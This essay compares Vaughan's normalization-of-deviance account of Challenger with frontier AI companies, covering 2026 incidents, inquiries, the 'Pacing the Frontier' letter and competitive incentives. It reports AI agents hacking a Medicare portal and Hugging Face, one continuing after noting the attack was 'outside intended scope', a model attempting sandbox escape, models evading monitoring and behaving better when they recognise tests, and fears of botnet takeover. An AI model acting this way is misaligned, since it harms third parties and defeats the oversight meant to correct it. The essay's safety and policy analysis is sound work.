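Some people involved thought the incidents were less serious than the headlines suggested. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". The portal was an old system that held no patient records, and the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the July attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

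Ordinary users were also at less risk than the coverage may have implied. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI made this comparison itself, but it makes sense that models with fewer safeguards would behave worse.

Hugging Face suffered more substantial harm, as agents obtained passwords and keys to its working systems, along with private source code. Early reassurances in Australia were also incomplete. Marles had said that the agent's visits to three other government sites were normal, but by 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

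OpenAI deserves little credit for the limited damage, because it did not know about either breach while it was happening. The Medicare agent found no patient records because the portal contained none. O-ring erosion had also caused no disaster before Challenger's last flight, but most of the other flaws NASA accepted never caused one. A minor incident is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show that a disaster is coming.

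### What the official inquiries have found

Australia's government completed a "rapid review" and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. It did not publish the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so outsiders cannot check which failures the recommendations were meant to fix.

The review recommended that the government consider making companies report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that they would welcome such a law, and that for now whether to notify was up to them. A deadline could have shortened the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and said nothing. It would not have shortened the weeks before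 that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. The planned regulator, which would evaluate models and oversee security during their development, might help more with detection.

Australia is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. HeadTopics reports that the Medicare agent broke no existing law, but the federal police said only that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties, which would give them less reason to wait until they know everything.

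The Australian documents, almost 100 pages released on 23 November, show what officials at Services Australia knew and whom they told, sometimes with times given to the minute. OpenAI has published nothing as detailed about its own staff. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, Axios reported. Those documents may show the reasoning behind the advice of 27 June and who approved the restart.

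## Where does the comparison between NASA and AI developers fail?

Internal records from OpenAI would fill gaps in the evidence, but language models would still differ from booster joints, and AI companies would still differ from NASA. Most of these differences only change where to look for the normalization of deviance, but one raises doubt about whether Vaughan's explanation applies at all. She was explaining why people at NASA believed a dangerous launch was safe, while many people at AI companies openly call their work dangerous.

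### What does a language model deviate from?

Vaughan could call O-ring erosion deviant because the design standard allowed none, but nobody writes a comparable standard for a language model. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Developers train a model and then test it to find out what it does, so it is often unclear what would count as deviant.

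Companies' published capability thresholds only partly support the comparison. A company that released a model above a threshold without the required safeguards would depart from its own written standard. But O-ring erosion was a malfunction, whereas a model that crosses a capability threshold may be working exactly as its developers hoped. Thresholds are therefore much more useful for judging a company's conduct than for judging whether its staff have come to tolerate a fault.

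A model's instructions are a closer equivalent to a design standard. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning that exploiting outside systems was "outside intended scope", and then continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. People can recognize this as a departure from the instructions without an engineering specification.

AI developers rarely publish a limit on how often a model may misbehave. NASA's engineers could compare O-ring erosion with a standard of zero, and later with their calculated maximum of 0.090 inch. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs. Without a limit, the obvious comparison for that figure is the previous model's rate, and the new rate then becomes the standard for the next model. If a company accepted a 10 per cent rise in the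 rate of some fault at every release, the rate would nearly double after seven releases (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95) without any single comparison looking alarming. At the pace of launches David Robinson oversaw at OpenAI, that would take about two years.

There is no evidence that any company has let a fault grow in this way. But Vaughan found that NASA's standard shifted with experience, so AI developers' lack of a fixed standard probably makes normalization more likely, as well as harder to prove.

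### Can anyone measure the damage?

NASA recovered its boosters from the sea, and inspectors measured the erosion of each O-ring to a thousandth of an inch. AI developers have no single part to inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, from both internal tests and real use, in which models tried to bypass guardrails, hijack websites or evade monitoring.

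A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose testers find misbehaviour in a share *m* of their runs, and the model recognises a share *r* of the runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its rate of misbehaviour when it does not recognise a test is then:

*m* / (1 − *r*)

If a model misbehaves in 1.5 per cent of tests, but recognises 90 per cent of them as tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves 15 per cent of the time when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. Nobody has shown that Opus 5.5 behaves like this, but interpreting a test result depends heavily on how often the model recognises tests, which testers can only estimate. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, wrote in September 2026 that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and needed new techniques, such as examining a model's internal workings.

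AI developers can measure failure rates far more precisely than NASA could, because they can run the same model through the same situation a thousand times. If a fault appears in 1.5 per cent of 1,000 runs, the margin of error is about three-quarters of a percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. NASA could only rule out a risk of disaster above about 12 per cent from its 24 safe flights. The margin of error for the AI tests accounts only for chance, and the tests may still differ from real use.

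Measurement did not protect NASA, because a calculated limit helped its engineers accept the O-ring erosion. People at AI companies may come to accept a fault by putting it in a mild category, such as OpenAI's "low-severity", instead of comparing it with a number. Barkett and colleagues concede that AI failures are harder to measure, but argue that this makes the problem more worrying because people cannot correct failures they cannot see. This is a good reason to worry about safety, but it is not evidence that AI developers have normalized any failures.

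### People who call their own work dangerous

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All were from companies building frontier models. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reported that a day later there were 1,224 signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

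Employees of frontier US AI companies signed a statement warning that a good outcome from AI was "not guaranteed" and that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

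Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted to be able to slow AI development if it ever became necessary. This was a more cautious request than a call to slow down, and someone could sign while believing that current work was safe enough. The signatories were also a small fraction of the employees at companies including Google and Meta.

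That September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that building AI too fast "is reckless" and that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He had changed his mind for two reasons. One was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which he feared could make it advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The other was the Hugging Face breach. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

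Amodei also urged every frontier company to act as if the breach had happened to it, which meant treating a rival's accident as a warning. NASA's engineers had gradually stopped seeing even damage to their own O-rings that way.

Some AI developers and former staff have spoken openly about the risks. Sam Altman wrote of GPT-6 Astra's growing abilities that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI capable of fully building its successors might increase the risk of people losing control. After leaving OpenAI, Robinson said of the problem of aligning AI that "we don't know how", as quoted by Zvi. At NASA, by contrast, Vaughan found that managers and engineers voiced worries in euphemisms, warning each other of "a long day" or "a bad day".

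The best reply is that people can recognise a danger in general and miss it in a particular case. NASA's safety officials wrote before the first shuttle flight that the vehicle was inherently risky, and the engineers still misjudged one joint. OpenAI had a framework for catastrophic risks when its on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue on 27 June.

Frequent warnings can also lose their force, as Vaughan thinks the word "catastrophe" did at NASA. Something similar could happen at companies where people casually discuss the end of the world. But if silence about a danger and constant talk about it both count as signs of normalization, nothing anyone says could count against the theory. Public warnings should count against it unless the people who give them ignore the danger when they make decisions.

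In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe the risks can be made this small, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the front while trying to raise the industry's standards.

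Zvi also describes Anthropic staff who expect to "muddle through" because they think their company is better run than its rivals. He is a critic paraphrasing private conversations, but if his account is accurate, the staff's confidence is closer to what Vaughan found at NASA than Amodei's public warnings are. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy", though he was defending the company's influence on its industry rather than the safety of a particular model. Still, six years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the safety of much more capable systems.

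### A knowing gamble

If the leaders of AI companies see the danger, they may be continuing because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

A simple model shows how this could lead a company to continue even if it thinks disaster is quite likely. Let *G* be what the company gains by keeping pace with its rivals, *L* what it would lose in a disaster, and *d* how much it would reduce the chance of disaster by slowing down. It keeps going if:

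*G* > *d* × *L*

This condition does not include the overall chance of disaster. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company puts that chance at 10 per cent and thinks that slowing down alone would reduce it only to 9.9 per cent, because rivals would carry on. Then *d* is 0.001, and the company keeps going if *G* is more than a thousandth of *L*. If an agreement among all the companies would cut the chance to 5 per cent, the same company should be willing to give up 50 times as much to take part. Someone could therefore sincerely call for everyone to slow down while continuing to build.

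Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips for training frontier models, rejected Amodei's proposal. If experiments had become unsafe, Huang said, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware. This is a fair challenge to anyone who warns of disaster and keeps working. According to the model, closing one company might hardly reduce the danger, but every company can make the same argument about itself.

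People can knowingly take a risk for unselfish reasons. Amodei argues that if careful companies refused to build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian states would build it first. Someone who builds AI because they accept that argument is taking a risk deliberately, but not out of the amoral calculation that Vaughan rejected as an explanation for Challenger.

Normalization and a knowing gamble can lead to the same release decision. They should leave different evidence behind:

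| Evidence | If staff have normalized the danger | If they are knowingly gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Private assessments before a decision | Rate the risk as low | Rate it as high, and give competition or benefits as the reason to continue |
| Ratings of a fault that keeps recurring | Become milder | Stay much the same while work continues |
| Differences between staff | Newcomers worry more than long-serving colleagues | Length of service makes little difference |
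| Rivals slow down, or a law makes them | The company sees little reason to follow | The company follows willingly |

Most of the public evidence concerns competition, including OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, and it supports the view that developers are knowingly gambling. Amodei now wants legislation because he thinks only a law can ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A company that wanted to slow down but feared losing its position would ask for such a law.

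But Anthropic has also slowed down without an agreement. It moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Staff who had normalized the danger would have seen no need for the delay, and a gambler would not have delayed for caution alone unless doing so did the company little harm.

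Anthropic may have lost little by postponing the start. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company's products kept coming out and that its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds were also due to buy the stock that day. Outsiders can't verify either the original start date or the new one. The post also cites Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. If he is right, Anthropic sacrificed more by holding back Mythos than by this postponement.

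Some people doubt that the warnings are sincere. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports scepticism about Anthropic's claims, and Tech Trenches treats them as a familiar sales pitch. Marketing may well influence how companies talk about risk, but it is a poor explanation for why more than 1,200 employees signed a letter or why people gave up their jobs.

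A knowing gamble seems to explain the overall pace of AI development better than normalization does, because industry leaders describe the danger and say they cannot deal with it alone. Normalization remains plausible for smaller decisions, such as those OpenAI's on-call staff made on 27 June. They seem not to have understood what they were looking at, and nobody has suggested that they weighed a catastrophe against a commercial lead. Vaughan's theory is most likely to apply to decisions like these, because it was about a working group and a specific fault.

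### Profit and Vaughan's theory of misconduct

Vaughan chose NASA as a case without a profit motive. She began with a theory of organisational misconduct that she had published in 1983 after studying corporate crime, and had adapted from the sociologist Robert Merton's work on why individuals break rules. In her version, three conditions together encourage people to break laws or rules to achieve their organisation's goals: competition and scarcity put pressure on the organisation to break them, its structure provides opportunities to do so, and regulators fail to deter it.

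NASA fit Vaughan's 1983 theory remarkably well, except that by her account it had not broken the rules. It competed for federal money and for supremacy in space, and budget cuts had created much the same scarcity that she associated with corporate crime. NASA's lack of a profit motive is therefore a smaller difference than it seems. The theory's three conditions were present in a case that Vaughan considered a mistake, so finding them at an AI company would not show that the company was guilty of misconduct.

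Frontier AI developers face intense competition and light regulation, as Vaughan found at NASA, but scarcity fits them less well. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Amodei was warning about a race that his own company, Anthropic, was winning. Companies also largely decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour. However, the leading companies are short of time and computing power more than money. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News.

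Broken rules are harder to find at AI developers than at NASA, because the companies write most of the rules themselves. Anthropic removed its promise to pause by revising its policy, which is not misconduct under Vaughan's definition, however unwise it may have been. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, but they can still revise them. If Altman misled OpenAI's board, as alleged, that would be misconduct, but the allegations mostly concern one executive, while Vaughan's 1983 theory is about pressures on a whole organisation.

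Profit does change what individuals stand to gain. Unlike NASA's managers, many AI employees own shares whose value depends on the next launch. But selling shares to the public forces a company to disclose risks. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October, mentioned the training delay and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so investors got a more reliable account of that trade-off than the public usually gets.

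Both theories can also be true of the same company. Vaughan thinks the normalization of deviance helps explain how respectable people come to commit misconduct, because harmful actions can seem ordinary to everyone around them. So far, her 1983 theory describes the circumstances of AI companies better than their documented conduct.

### Can a company take a model back?

NASA could not recall Challenger after ignition, but an AI company can offer a model to a few customers first and withdraw it if something goes wrong, as OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, responding to Amodei's September essay, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

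Withdrawing a released model would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the research model that led the attack was never intended for release. OpenAI's agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios. A developer cannot withdraw a model once someone has stolen its weights, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its next training run.

The closest equivalent to a shuttle launch may therefore be the start of training, or the moment staff begin using a model inside the company. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment at both points. It would also make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what qualifies.

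The ability to withdraw a model can also encourage people to leave doubts unresolved. Barkett and colleagues point out that releasing a model in stages helps only if each stage requires new evidence of safety. A company that moves to the next stage unless someone proves harm has reversed the burden of proof, as NASA did.

### How good is the evidence?

Vaughan drew on 122,000 pages of documents and 160 interview transcripts, which NASA's procedures made especially useful. Participants signed the documents at every level of the Flight Readiness Review, so she could identify who had taken part in a decision and compare their later testimony with what they had done at the time. She notes that researchers studying misconduct usually struggle to get any written records.

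The evidence about AI companies comes mainly from their own reports, leaks and the testimony of former employees. Companies choose what to publish, and readers often can't identify the source of a leak. Former employees can be well informed, as Robinson was, but worried people are more likely to resign and write about it than contented ones. Robinson called the genre "something of a cliché". Many of these critics also worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent critics.

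Vaughan believed that NASA was guilty of misconduct until she read its internal procedures. People who judge AI companies today have something close to the newspaper stories and official summary she started with, and her experience is a warning about relying on them. Internal records could make a company look better or worse than its public reports do. They might show that a seemingly reckless decision followed a sensible procedure, or that reviewers ignored an engineer's objection in a review that sounded careful.

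The AI record has one advantage over NASA's. Companies have published dated safety frameworks, system cards and incident reports before any disaster on the scale that Amodei fears, without knowing which faults would matter. A researcher could choose several faults now and follow how companies treat them, instead of studying only the one that led to an accident.
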